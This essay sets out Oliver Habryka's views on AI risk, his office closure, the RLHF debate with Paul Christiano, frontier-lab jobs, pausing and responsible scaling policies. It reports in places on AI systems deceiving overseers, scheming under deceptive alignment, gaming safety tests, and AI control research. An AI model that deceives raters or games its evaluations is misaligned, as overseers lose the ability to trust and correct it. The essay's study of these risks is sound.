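# Oliver Habryka's views on AI risk, timelines, pausing and regulation

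## Habryka's work and his estimates of AI risk and timelines

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, best known for the internet forum LessWrong. He often comments publicly on the danger of advanced AI, the companies that build it and what governments should do about it. Earlier, he ran the first EA Global, a conference for the effective altruism (EA) movement. EA tries to do the most good with given resources and supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety. In Lightcone Infrastructure's fundraising post of 30 November 2024, he wrote that he had run LessWrong and its parent organisation for seven years, and that activity on the forum had grown four- or fivefold since 2017. In *Lightcone Infrastructure*, a funding appeal on Manifund, he also credits his team with starting the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for research on making AI systems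 pursue what their makers or users intend.

His influence comes mostly from hosting and funding other people's thinking. In the 2024 post he estimated that ideas from LessWrong had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of five large AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepMind and xAI). He made this estimate while asking readers for $3 million, but he supported it with examples. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was an early LessWrong poster and credits the forum's best-known writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, for his decision to work on AGI. Habryka also helps manage the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, and his team helped build software that several funders used to give away more than $100 million in five years.

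Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models and are closest to building AGI. Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, whether or not it makes them safer. "Timelines" are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level, such as matching human experts. P(doom) is a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation, so two people can give the same number and still disagree.

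### The closing of the Berkeley offices

In August 2021 Lightcone opened an office in Berkeley for people working on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something equally final), effective altruists and "rationalists", members of the community around LessWrong that tries to improve how people reason. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), Lightcone estimated that 500 to 600 people had used the office, including guests. Rent was $70,000 a month, and food and drink cost about $35,000 a month. Three research organisations had their main office there. In late January 2023 Habryka's colleague Ben Pace told members that the office would close on 24 March.

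Habryka had built an office on the assumption that the existing network of EA, alignment and rationality groups was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, so helping it grow was the most useful thing he could do. He closed the office while it was still busy because he no longer believed this, and thought it likely enough that such growth was harming the world that he could not justify the effort and money. He thought he might well return to the work later with new conviction.

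The collapse of FTX explains part of the change. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was among effective altruism's largest donors. It went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Habryka wrote that the collapse had sharply reduced his trust in the movement but that his doubts were older, and he had indeed written his long list of worries a month earlier, in October 2022. He thought the scale of FTX was exceptional, but it troubled him that the habits behind it were close to normal for the wider movement. The habits he named were a loose relationship to honesty and a readiness to push through aggressive plans because the expected good seemed to outweigh everything else.

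Money may have mattered more than Habryka said. FTX's charitable arm had been one of Lightcone's three big funders. In the 2024 Lightcone Infrastructure post, he wrote that two of the three had dropped out, that FTX's estate had sued, and that Lightcone had returned about half of what FTX had given it. During 2023 Lightcone cut its spending from $8 million a year to $3 million. An office that cost well over $1 million a year would have been hard to keep, whatever he thought of the movement.

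He did come back. Lightcone had bought a hotel in Berkeley for $16.5 million, and after about $6 million of renovation it opened the property as Lighthaven, a campus for conferences and research programmes in the same field. But his doubts continued after the office closed. In November 2024 Habryka still thought the harm done by his wider social circle was comparable in size to the good done by AI safety, and that it was unclear which was larger. In Lightcone Infrastructure's fundraising post of 13 December 2025, he wrote that Lightcone had substantially shaped how the world deals with AI, "probably for the better", but this was a judgement of his own organisation, not of the wider circle.

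### The list of October 2022

Habryka posted the October 2022 list to the office's members when they asked how the office could be doing harm. It contains more than a dozen worries, some about machines and some about people. They are in no strict order, but they form an argument when arranged in sequence.

Habryka thought it was a bad idea to train AI models directly on the internet. He wrote that supervision is much harder there, and that the environment pushes a system toward acting as an agent and toward deception, since misleading people is useful for almost any goal the system might have. He also thought such training leads to products that draw more money into AI.

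A few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Habryka wrote that he expected AI to seem "very aligned and sympathetic" to executives at AI companies quite soon, and also to many alignment researchers and much of the public. The AI would not need a deep understanding of human psychology, because developers would push it into the patterns of speech that people associate with being harmless and trustworthy. One of the methods he blamed was RLHF, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He did not call this a catastrophe in itself, since an AI that merely seems nice has taken no power from anyone. In his view, the damage comes later, when somebody needs to stop the research or spend heavily on alignment and the people in charge see no reason to.

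Habryka saw no method that would make AI very useful for doing alignment research, though he said it would be great if someone found one. He expected nothing from "eliciting latent knowledge", a research programme that tries to get a model to report what it actually knows, or from training models to imitate people and hoping the imitations turn out helpful.

Habryka argued that talking about the danger of AGI had mostly made people excited about it and keen to race to build it, and that people who worried about AGI had done a very substantial share of the work that brought it closer. He considered a more innocent explanation, that EA and alignment circles attract clever people who are open to weird ideas and would be good at AI research anyway, but thought it somewhat less likely. He also thought a lot of alignment research looked suspiciously like capabilities research. He put this down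 to social advantage, because a researcher who can describe the same work both ways gets credit from both camps. He thought other researchers were mainly trying to make the field look respectable. Because he believed that humanity's chances of survival go up "a good amount" with more time, he concluded that the community should try to delay AI, even if that meant conflict with the labs.

Habryka presented this as a statement of his beliefs and gave little evidence for most of it. The claim about recruitment has the most support. In January 2023 he added that the alignment, EA and rationality communities had played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Legg's case fits this. Somewhat awkwardly, the story that counts against LessWrong in the list is one that Habryka later told donors as proof of the forum's reach. Both uses can be right, because influence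 on the founders of AI companies shows the forum's reach even if the effects were harmful.

He was also suspicious of his own motives. His social world was becoming more professional and losing what he had liked about it, and he observed that people in that position often invent elaborate reasons for preferring the old ways. He could follow almost any conversation between machine-learning researchers but was not one himself, and he felt threatened as the field came to treat advanced technical skill as a requirement for being heard. He feared being excluded from inner circles, and also that he had created one. Under social pressure, he had kept interesting but slightly awkward people out of the offices, which he now called "probably a terrible mistake". These admissions weaken the social half of the list more than the technical half, because whether a model trained on the internet learns to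 deceive does not depend on how he felt about the people around him.

### Whether trial and error could solve alignment

One commenter under the announcement replied that Habryka and Pace had done far more good than they believed, because alignment is easier than they believed. The commenter had cut their own estimate of AI doom from 80% to between 1 and 10%, for three reasons. They argued that deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal, is improbable, because a model will grasp the goal its trainers set before it understands the world well enough to scheme. They also argued that Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once someone optimises for it, does less damage in practice than theorists fear, and that experimental findings generalise surprisingly far. If these claims are right, researchers can find failures in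 real systems and fix them one after another, and the experimentalists whom Lightcone housed were doing valuable work.

One reader objected that models currently learn in the reverse order, first absorbing a general picture of the world from text and only later, in fine-tuning, learning what their overseers want. The commenter pointed to research that builds human preferences into the first stage, and gave a 50 to 70% chance that developers would adopt that plan or a successor to it. Another reader asked why easy alignment would prove that Lightcone had done any good. A bystander gave the best answer in the thread, arguing that each new researcher adds to both safety and capabilities. If alignment is easy, the gain in safety is larger, but if it is very hard, that gain is marginal and the harm from advancing capabilities remains.

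The main disagreement between Habryka and the commenter is about AI that seems trustworthy. Trial and error works only when people can see the errors, and Habryka argued that the people whose job is to notice them will stop being able to. Relying on trial and error therefore requires believing, as the commenter did, that models will not hide their failings. If the commenter is right, the worry that AI cannot help with alignment research also loses most of its force. Whether warnings feed the race is a separate question, but a faster race would do less harm if the labs could repair their systems as they went.

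Habryka gave a loss of trust as his reason for closing the offices, and the optimist's case does not address it. Dishonesty, status-seeking and a taste for ruthless plans would be bad in a movement even if its technical problem were easy. The commenter, though optimistic, also thought the closure was right.

In 2022 Habryka saw no way to get much alignment research out of AI. His view had shifted by 2024, when he wrote in the Lightcone Infrastructure post that much of the remaining hope lay in using the early AGI systems already available. He wanted to build AI tools for research and reasoning into LessWrong. He still does not think alignment is easy. In December 2025 he listed, among the worst predictions of the LessWrong worldview, the belief that people should solve alignment instead of avoiding superintelligence for a long while.

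### Probabilities, timelines and AI 2027

No dated p(doom) from Habryka has been found, nor any median year for AGI, though he may have given one in a comment or an interview. He does sometimes give numerical forecasts. In the Lightcone Infrastructure post of December 2025, he put the chance that Anthropic would go public in 2026 at around 35%. But his dated statements about catastrophe and timing are in words, so it is impossible to measure how far his estimates have moved.

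The 2023 LessWrong dialogue *AI Timelines* gives median estimates from three forecasters, none of them Habryka, of how long it would take before AI could automate 99% of the jobs that people did fully remotely in 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo said 4 years, Ajeya Cotra 13 and Ege Erdil 40.

In the October 2022 list, the earliest of his own statements, Habryka wrote that he had been "feeling a bunch of doom" about many things, but he gave no odds of extinction. In November 2024 he wrote that AGI was coming "uncomfortably fast" and that choosing to build machines beyond human comprehension and control would be "quite bad for the world". In December 2025 he wanted more of humanity to realise that AI would be a big deal, "probably reasonably soon". He refers to the danger in all of these statements but doesn't give a date in any of them.

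He comes nearest to one in his comments on *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that narrates how AI might reach superintelligence within a few years. By his account, the AI Futures team wrote the text and supplied all the data and forecasts, while Lightcone worked on the website and presentation. Readers could easily take the forecast for Habryka's because of Lightcone's role. Scott Alexander, whom Habryka counts among those who share the credit for the scenario, also told his readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 413* that Lightcone designed the site. The AI Futures team paid Lightcone around $100,000, which was less than the staff time cost. Habryka claims about 30% of the credit for the scenario's impact, while the team estimates Lightcone's share at closer to 15%. By his count, the site has had more than 9 million views.

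Habryka wrote that the timelines in *AI 2027* "are too short". This doesn't establish how much later he expects AGI, since the remark would fit a forecast of 2030 as well as one of 2040. He called the scenario's picture of alignment "hilariously over-optimistic", because in one of its endings humanity slows down and then rather suddenly has an aligned superintelligence. He also thought some of the forecasting models behind it were confused, and too complicated for their own authors to follow. Even so, he expected reality to end up closer to *AI 2027* than to any other story of the future he had seen.

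Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland's own forecasts were later than 2027, according to figures that a reader quoted back to the AI Futures Project on its blog. The most likely year for AGI was 2029 for Kokotajlo and 2028 for Lifland. Their medians for a "superhuman coder", a milestone in automated programming, were 2030 and 2033 respectively. A most likely year can fall well before a median when a forecaster gives a lot of probability to late dates.

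Lightcone also built the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Habryka said the book emphasised many more of the points he cares most about than *AI 2027* did. Lightcone reported in *Our 2026 Fundraiser* that it was also working on a sequel to *AI 2027*.

Habryka most recently commented on timing in passing, in a conversation around mid-2026 about improving charitable funding, which his interviewer, Chen, published as *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*. Habryka wanted to start with quarterly grant rounds and expected to shorten them, eventually to something like monthly, as AI takes off and things get crazier. Chen warns that the transcript was edited by AI and can distort a speaker's meaning, so the exact wording deserves little weight.

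## Whether safety-minded people should work at frontier labs

Much of the argument about lab jobs concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Former OpenAI researchers founded it in 2021, promising to put safety first, and people from effective altruism and LessWrong have funded it and worked there. Habryka gave his opinion of the company in January 2023, when he explained to members of Lightcone's offices how growing their community might do harm.

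Habryka described Anthropic's plan as doing a lot of capabilities research to earn "a seat at the table when AI gets really dangerous". Its people would then be more careful and reasonable than their rivals, and this would somehow decide whether AI went well. He did not think the plan was "inherently doomed", but he objected that it relied on trusting Anthropic's leaders. He wrote that he was only marginally better at judging their moral character than he had been at judging that of FTX's leaders. Without that trust, he argued, Anthropic was just one more competitor in an arms race.

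Habryka was saying that he could not tell good leaders from bad ones at a distance, not accusing Anthropic of fraud. Outsiders did have little evidence to go on. Around the same time, an engineer thinking of applying to Anthropic listed what had made the company seem trustworthy: a few approving tweets, the story that OpenAI's most safety-conscious researchers had started it, and its funders' ties to effective altruism. Those funders included Bankman-Fried. The engineer admitted that the things on this list were perhaps a silly basis for an opinion of an AGI company.

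Trust is especially important in this plan because the capabilities research comes first and adds to the race straight away, while the careful behaviour comes later, when the company will have to give up the most for it. In the discussion that followed the office announcement, Habryka wrote that most people at Anthropic worked on capabilities. He thought they did so partly to give alignment researchers access to the best models, but even more to gain standing with the other labs. He called this goal "not crazy" in substance but had doubts about the strategy as a whole. One reader replied that he had missed the simpler motive of building a godlike AI before anyone else did.

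Habryka had also suggested a way to find out whether Anthropic could stop if its leaders wanted to. Around the start of 2023, another LessWrong user proposed an anonymous survey of the company's engineers and researchers, and credited Habryka with suggesting roughly the same question a year earlier. People who build large language models would rate, from 1 to 10, how likely they would be to stop work for two years on full pay if Dario Amodei, the chief executive, asked them to and they would lose their jobs for refusing. In a second version, they would answer as if Anthropic and OpenAI both seemed to be one to three years from building AGI.

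Low scores would count against the plan, because a halt achieves little if the engineers leave for a rival. High scores would be weaker evidence in its favor, because engineers can easily promise restraint on a form and, as the user who proposed the survey pointed out, a company that doubles in size every year or two soon has a different staff. The survey also asks only what engineers would do if Amodei called a halt, while Habryka's main doubt was whether the leaders would call one. The same user had heard, third-hand, of an employee who trusted Amodei to do the right thing when the time came. Such a person might well answer 10, but would presumably also keep building for as long as Amodei wished. An Anthropic employee in the discussion thought the vast majority of engineers there took the risk of extinction seriously and would be happy to stop. Nobody appears to have published results from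 such a survey.

### Whether safety work has sped up AI

Habryka's worry about Anthropic is part of a broader worry that people who fear AGI keep bringing it closer. In January 2023 he wrote that he would feel better about a world without DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, all of which he thought his own communities had helped to found, though he was "quite uncertain" about this. DeepMind's link to those communities is its co-founder Shane Legg. At OpenAI, Amodei oversaw safety teams and co-led the development of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He took up language models partly because he wanted a system people could talk to about human values and correct with feedback.

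Habryka described Anthropic's origins in a 2022 comment, warning that he might be totally wrong. A former OpenAI employee had pointed out that nobody from OpenAI's seven-person alignment team had gone to Anthropic. Habryka thought this was true but misleading, because many people who had joined OpenAI out of concern for safety worked there in other roles, including engineering. He said they disagreed with the leadership, mostly over safety, and that when Amodei left, he took a lot of research and engineering talent with him, including, Habryka had heard, two of the four top engineers. Other people who cared about safety left at about the same time for research groups or independent work. If he is right, Anthropic, a new frontier lab, got much of its engineering talent because people were concerned about safety.

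It is much harder to say how far all this moved the date of AGI. One reader thought Habryka believed the effect might be more than a decade. Habryka appears to have replied that a decade was "quite extreme" as an average estimate, and to have put the probability that people close to the rationality community had sped things up by more than that at about 3%. The reason given was that within ten years computing would have become cheap enough for somebody else to try the same methods. Another commenter guessed five years, and nobody in the exchange offered a calculation.

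Habryka also seems to have come to give more weight to the benefits. In a later, undated exchange about programmes that bring people into AI safety, one participant argued that the programmes had probably done net harm if the three labs count among their results. The reply, whose reasoning another participant credits to Habryka, was that anyone who counts harms this broadly must count benefits just as broadly. These include a long public record of taking the danger seriously and a body of ideas that people draw on when deciding what to do about AI. The commenter thought these benefits might outweigh the harm from acceleration, but still found it "pretty plausible" that the total was strongly negative.

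### RLHF as a test case

Habryka complains that much alignment research is hard to tell from capabilities research, and RLHF is the easiest case to examine. The method starts with a language model that can already continue a piece of text. People compare pairs of its answers and choose the better one in each pair. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the reward model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Equal scores give an even chance, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Developers then adjust the language model by trial and error so that its answers score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Supervised fine-tuning is a simpler alternative that trains the model to imitate good answers people have written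 or selected.

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He expected training on human judgments to eventually run into serious trouble, because people can't always tell whether an action is good, and a capable system might behave well only until it could overpower its overseers. But he thought researchers would learn more about these problems once a basic version was working, and that more ambitious methods would need the same parts. He argued that RLHF had little effect on the labs' revenue at the time, and that someone would have developed it anyway once it became important to revenue.

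Habryka disagreed in a comment under the post, which he linked to in his message of January 2023. He was "very confused" that Christiano could think this so soon after ChatGPT, which Habryka thought differed little from GPT-3 except for RLHF. A raw language model is hard to sell because it may ramble, ignore the request or produce something offensive. Habryka thought RLHF gave developers finer control over such behaviour than supervised fine-tuning did, and that earlier chatbots had failed largely because they lacked that control. He estimated that ChatGPT alone had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in capabilities research, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF.

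Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that ordinary people could easily use, and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He also objected that if Habryka gave every important event in AI that much credit, their effects would add up to far more than the total variation in investment.

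Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, that it varied by about 50% from year to year, and that products such as ChatGPT explained half of this variation. Products therefore explained $50 billion to $125 billion, and $10 billion was 8% to 20% of that. Christiano had assumed a much narrower definition of investment. Under the broad one, he was probably happy to accept an increase of 2 to 5%. He also withdrew part of his objection about adding up the effects, because the standard deviations of independent causes don't simply add up the way their variances do. A hundred independent causes worth $10 billion each produce a standard deviation of only $100 billion.

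By the end, Christiano and Habryka were not far apart. Christiano estimated that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT brought AGI one to four weeks closer, while Habryka's estimate was nearer to 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka thought the extra money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment, and he allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race enormously. He worried more about the number of competitors than about the lost weeks. He thought Google and Microsoft were much less careful than the people then leading the AGI labs, and he expected their commitment to AI to make regulation harder. Another commenter doubted that regulation would be harder, since large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals and a sudden shock might make the public more willing to regulate.

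While the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* was still going on, UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users two months after its launch, and Habryka's side of the exchange raised its estimate of the product's impact by half. Then Microsoft released a chatbot known as Sydney, which was often hostile to its users. One commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka's side took its behaviour as a sign that supervised training could not produce a saleable product. This is weak evidence, because the account of Sydney's training was a guess and, as another reader pointed out, Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models trained without RLHF did not. Christiano had a better comparison. He had seen real but modest differences on similar tasks between two OpenAI models, one with supervised tuning and one with RLHF. But average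 quality on ordinary tasks may be a poor guide to how a chatbot behaves when thousands of people are trying to provoke it, which is what a company most needs to know before releasing one.

Even with the higher estimate, Habryka's figures imply that ChatGPT brought AGI forward by months rather than years, and RLHF accounts for only part of that. On these numbers, RLHF research sped up AI far less than the founding of the labs may have. Christiano agreed that RLHF was the lesser danger. He thought the best argument that safety-minded people had done harm was that they had helped train language models at all.

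Habryka also feared that RLHF would make unaligned systems look aligned. If a rater cannot tell a true answer from a convincing false one, both earn the same reward, and a more capable system has a reason to deceive whenever deception scores better. Christiano accepted that models trained this way would probably aim for high ratings even by harmful means. But he argued that researchers can still train models without RLHF and study what goes wrong, and that if researchers avoided RLHF, companies would hide the same faults with cruder fixes. His reply addresses the risk of misleading researchers better than the risk of misleading executives and the public, who mostly see the finished product.

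### Safety jobs and capabilities jobs

Whether a particular person should take a job at a lab depends partly on the work, since protecting a lab's models from theft may slow the race slightly, while training larger models speeds it up. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a feed of brief posts on LessWrong, Samin told readers to work on alignment at Anthropic if they must, but to do nothing there that advances capabilities. Another commenter thought that even capabilities work there was probably somewhat good for the world, but that most altruistic people could do something better.

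Habryka's doubts about alignment research make it harder to separate safety work from capabilities work, because a job with "safety" in its title can still mainly improve the product. A new Anthropic employee reported easily avoiding capabilities work and feeling no pressure to do it. The employee guessed that the same would be true at DeepMind but not at OpenAI.

No dated statement has been found in which Habryka tells safety-minded people in general to take or refuse lab jobs, though he may have made one in a comment or a talk. The closest thing to a rule is a rough test from the undated exchange on recruitment programmes, in which the commenter whose reasoning matches Habryka's thought some programmes were very good for the world and others very bad. By this test, the bad ones mostly send people to places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining personal power,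 while the good ones put people in positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. Most jobs at a frontier lab would seem to fail this test, but the commenter was judging programmes and said the test was only a short version of a more complicated view.

In a 2023 dialogue with the LessWrong user kave, Habryka discussed the related problem of how to act within an ecosystem that might be bad for the world. One reader, responding to the dialogue's point about a "talent-funnel", suggested that LessWrong could publish posts for people who felt guilty about working on capabilities. The reader also wanted public notes on organisations, to warn applicants if a group was advancing capabilities or rarely hired for alignment. Another reader wanted Habryka to publish more of his own opinions on particular questions, because hearing him say that an influential group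 made no sense had helped them trust their own confusion.

The nearest thing to such a warning came from Raemon, a colleague of Habryka's on the LessWrong team. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, Raemon (2024) argued that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, should stop advertising jobs at OpenAI, which he considered manipulative and reckless. He thought it should drop Anthropic's jobs too, but found that case less clear. The person who runs the board replied that a listing was not an endorsement, and that the board now posted only information security and direct safety roles at OpenAI. The public statements found so far don't include Habryka's own opinion on these listings, which may differ from Raemon's.

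The only dated remark found from Habryka about Anthropic in 2025 and 2026 is his estimate of the odds that it would go public. *‘Anthropic’ directory*, an annotated reading list on Gwern Branwen's website, lists an earlier discussion on his LessWrong feed about the company's lifetime non-disparagement agreements. These agreements bear directly on his 2023 objection, because former employees are among the few people who can judge the leaders' character from experience, and a secret promise not to criticise the company keeps that evidence from everyone else. Anthropic has since stopped using such agreements and no longer enforces the old ones.

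### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who shares most of Habryka's fears, makes the best case for joining a frontier lab. He spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, before moving to Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that sets out how Claude should think and behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thought Anthropic might well play an important part in such a disaster, and that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

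Carlsmith went anyway because he thought this might be the most useful work he could do. Instructions for increasingly powerful AI could matter in ways nobody has foreseen, and his training suited the task. He admitted that most of the danger probably comes from AI that disobeys its instructions, which better instructions may do little to prevent. He also wanted to see how a lab works after years of writing about the subject from a distance.

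He thought Anthropic was good for the world on balance, but he was less confident of this than he would have liked. A frontier lab can study the most capable models, publish alarming results, set an example for the industry and support regulation with unusual credibility. He thought these benefits outweighed Anthropic's contribution to the race. He argued that even if he was wrong about the company, a safety researcher there could still do good, because one person's work can have a different effect from the institution's. His examples were Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, who both work on safety at Anthropic.

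Carlsmith acknowledged that Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who work on AI safety, which invites groupthink and may make others reluctant to criticise it, and that he was adding to the problem. He had agreed to seek approval only for public writing about his work there, and could otherwise publish freely as long as he made clear that he spoke for himself. He knew that his colleagues and salary could still change what he believed. In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, one reader asked why he would accept shares in a company whose models he might one day have to call unsafe. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real, especially for the company's leaders, but that he would keep the shares for now. He might give the money away, though he also valued the security and freedom it would bring him and his family, and he might give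 up the shares later if his role or the situation changed.

Habryka and Carlsmith both want AI development to slow down, but they seem to disagree about some facts. Habryka tends to think that one product or company can change the pace of the whole field, so an additional lab does serious harm. Carlsmith also considers Anthropic's effect on the race harmful, but he thinks the company can do more good than harm. He finds the current landscape less worrying with Anthropic than without it, though he warns that this comparison must account for what its staff would otherwise be doing. Better evidence on how much each new competitor speeds up the others could narrow this disagreement.

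Evidence about Anthropic's leaders would be harder to get, and Habryka and Carlsmith differ there mostly in judgment. Carlsmith is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple its business. He thinks a time may come when it should leave the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would. Shareholders might also try to stop it. According to one commenter, investors can't dismiss Amodei by themselves because of a trust that controlled three of the five board seats in late 2024, but a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers first. In 2023 Habryka treated this kind of uncertainty as a reason to doubt that supporting Anthropic did any good. Carlsmith took it as a reason to go and see for himself, and to leave if he decided he had made a mistake.

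## Slowing and pausing frontier AI development

In his October 2022 list, Habryka said he wanted the EA and AI alignment communities to try to delay AI to give humanity more time, even if that meant conflict with the labs. Few people in AI safety argued for this publicly at the time. He did not say how long the delay should be or who should impose it.

In the same list, which Lightcone published in 2023, Habryka counted slowing AI, "pivotal acts" and intelligence enhancement among the best chances of avoiding extinction. A pivotal act is a single large action, usually taken by a small group using powerful AI, that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys humanity. The standard example is an AI that disables every other advanced computer chip. The main difficulty is that an AI able to do this would already be very dangerous. Intelligence enhancement means making people smarter,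 for instance through genetic engineering, so that they have a better chance of solving alignment.

Habryka complained that people around him could barely consider such plans. Influential people had asked him to delete LessWrong posts and comments that argued that intelligence enhancement was worth working on or that OpenAI did not take alignment very seriously, or to threaten the writers with moderation. None of these people had first posted a counterargument.

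### What a delay would be for

Late in 2023, after the British government's AI safety summit and a US executive order on AI, Habryka and Nate Soares discussed the value of extra time in *How much to update on recent AI governance moves?* (2023). Habryka said that without a lot of regulation, his median was about ten years, with roughly a 25% chance of twenty. He did not define the milestone, though the conversation was about AGI that could kill everyone. His fundraising posts and his remarks on *AI 2027* contain no median forecast.

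Habryka thought regulation might add another ten years. Governments had made many industries slower and more expensive, and he hoped they would do the same to AI and chip manufacturing, even if most people never came to fear AI. Soares thought this was possible but unlikely, because he believed regulators usually take decades, and sometimes one or two disasters, to move from requiring paperwork to banning something in practice. He also said that a more efficient training method could defeat rules that limit only computing power. Habryka replied that rules based on tests of what a model can do would often still apply to a system trained that way, and Soares agreed that these would be somewhat more robust.

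Habryka described his ideas for using the time as rough. He wanted faster progress on uploads, which are working copies of human minds in software, and on genetic or other ways of making people smarter. He also wanted to use AI to help people agree not to build more AI. For example, two labs could give their secrets to AI negotiators in a sealed environment. The negotiators would draft an agreement and then shut down without revealing the secrets.

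Soares had watched ten years of alignment work and was not impressed by how much could be done in that time. He thought the plans with a real chance needed thirty to fifty years. Habryka was reluctant to extrapolate from the past, because the danger had become much easier to explain and he expected many more people to do useful work on it. Even on his figures, enhancing embryos for intelligence would help only if it began almost at once, because the children would need about twenty years to become researchers, which is as long as his median estimate and the whole extra decade combined. Uploads and methods for enhancing adults fit his schedule better, if anyone can make them work.

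### How a responsible scaling policy works

While Habryka was looking for ways to buy time, much of the AI safety field took up a different idea, the responsible scaling policy (RSP), in which a lab publishes the safeguards it will have in place before it trains or releases more capable models. ARC Evals (later METR), a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, promoted the idea, and Anthropic adopted the first RSP on 19 September 2023.

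Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, such as an attack with a biological weapon, or if it completed half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic would test for these abilities each time its effective training compute grew fourfold. Before training or releasing an ASL-3 model, it would protect the model against theft and have experts try to extract dangerous information from it. Anthropic would pause if it became able to build a model before it could meet the standards for that model. ASL-4 was for more dangerous systems, and Anthropic promised to define it before training its first ASL-3 model.

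Evan Hubinger, who helped draft Anthropic's policy, made the most ambitious case for this approach in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He thought researchers could reliably test whether a model was able to do something dangerous, with fine-tuning and careful engineering, but not yet whether it would choose to. He therefore wanted labs to rely on the first kind of test while models were weak, and to admit that nobody knew what evidence would show that a stronger model was safe. Governments would turn the voluntary policies into law. Once models became capable of taking over, a lab would have to understand its model's internal workings well enough to rule out hidden goals, or stop scaling until it did.

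Hubinger argued that this gave governments something definite to adopt, whereas people calling for a pause rarely said what should end it. Anyone with a condition in mind could ask labs to write it into their policies. He also argued that companies would more readily agree to limits on future models than to giving up money now. He sympathized with people who wanted a permanent stop, but he thought it was unrealistic and expected the best route to one to be an RSP with thresholds that no lab could meet.

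### Habryka's objections

Habryka discussed responsible scaling policies with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023). Some online copies omit the speakers' names, but the points made by the speaker who criticizes the policies match Habryka's signed comments from the same period, and the speaker who defends them describes Greenblatt's research.

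Habryka first objected to the name "responsible scaling policy" (RSP), which he thought implied that responsible scaling was possible, that a lab should keep scaling by default, and that the speed of scaling was what mattered most. He also disliked ARC Evals' definition, in which an RSP "specifies" what level of AI a developer can handle safely, because a company can only say what it believes it can handle. Greenblatt agreed that the name was bad and that the definition should speak of claims, but he did not think this did much harm. He thought a written claim would at least give critics something to dispute and employees something to cite when they objected.

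The more serious complaint was that Anthropic's policy had no condition that could force the company to stop. In comments on LessWrong that autumn, Habryka argued that the security requirements were a checklist Anthropic could complete whenever it was willing to pay, and that they did not depend on anything researchers might discover about the models.

Suppose a lab expects to cross its danger threshold in six months and has promised to add better security before going further. It will stop only if the security work takes longer than six months, and only for the extra time, so eight months of work would mean a two-month stop. The lab can shorten or avoid the stop by starting the work earlier or hiring more people. Now suppose it has promised instead to stop if testers catch the model deceiving them in more than one trial in a thousand, and to resume only when a new version passes. Whether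 it stops then depends on how the model behaves. Removing the deception might take a month or ten years, and more money might not help.

Hubinger replied that Anthropic would still have to pause if it built an ASL-3 model before finishing the security work. He accepted that this was a fairly weak commitment, but thought it suited the danger, since a model that had only just reached ASL-3 would pose little risk if nobody released or stole it. He expected the conditions for ASL-4 to matter much more. Habryka thought it was misleading to call the existing promise a commitment to pause at all.

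Hubinger thought there was a reasonable chance that the security rules would cause a pause, and Habryka set up a prediction market on the question. Early on, traders put the chance of a pause of at least a month at 35%. By April 2026 the price was close to zero, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. This supports Habryka's reading of the security rules. It is weaker evidence about whether they made Anthropic safer, because a company that finishes its safeguards on time has no need to pause.

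Habryka suggested replacing RSPs with "Conditional Pause Commitments", in which companies would say when they would stop trying to build AGI and when they would start again. Greenblatt liked the term, though he thought it left out the safeguards. Habryka saw a problem with his own proposal, because a company that must pass a particular test before continuing has a strong reason to train its models to pass, whether or not they become safer. He did not expect anyone to devise a test that would stay reliable under billions of dollars of such pressure.

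### Greenblatt and Karnofsky's defences

Greenblatt was more hopeful about testing because he worked on "control". Control researchers assume that a model may have harmful goals, and try to show that it could not do anything seriously dangerous without being caught. He gave a 70% chance that researchers would have good arguments of this kind for early AI systems powerful enough to transform research, such as models that speed up machine-learning work thirtyfold. He estimated that control would cut the risk from such systems by a factor of three to five, but make them about half as useful. He acknowledged that control would stop working as models became much more capable.

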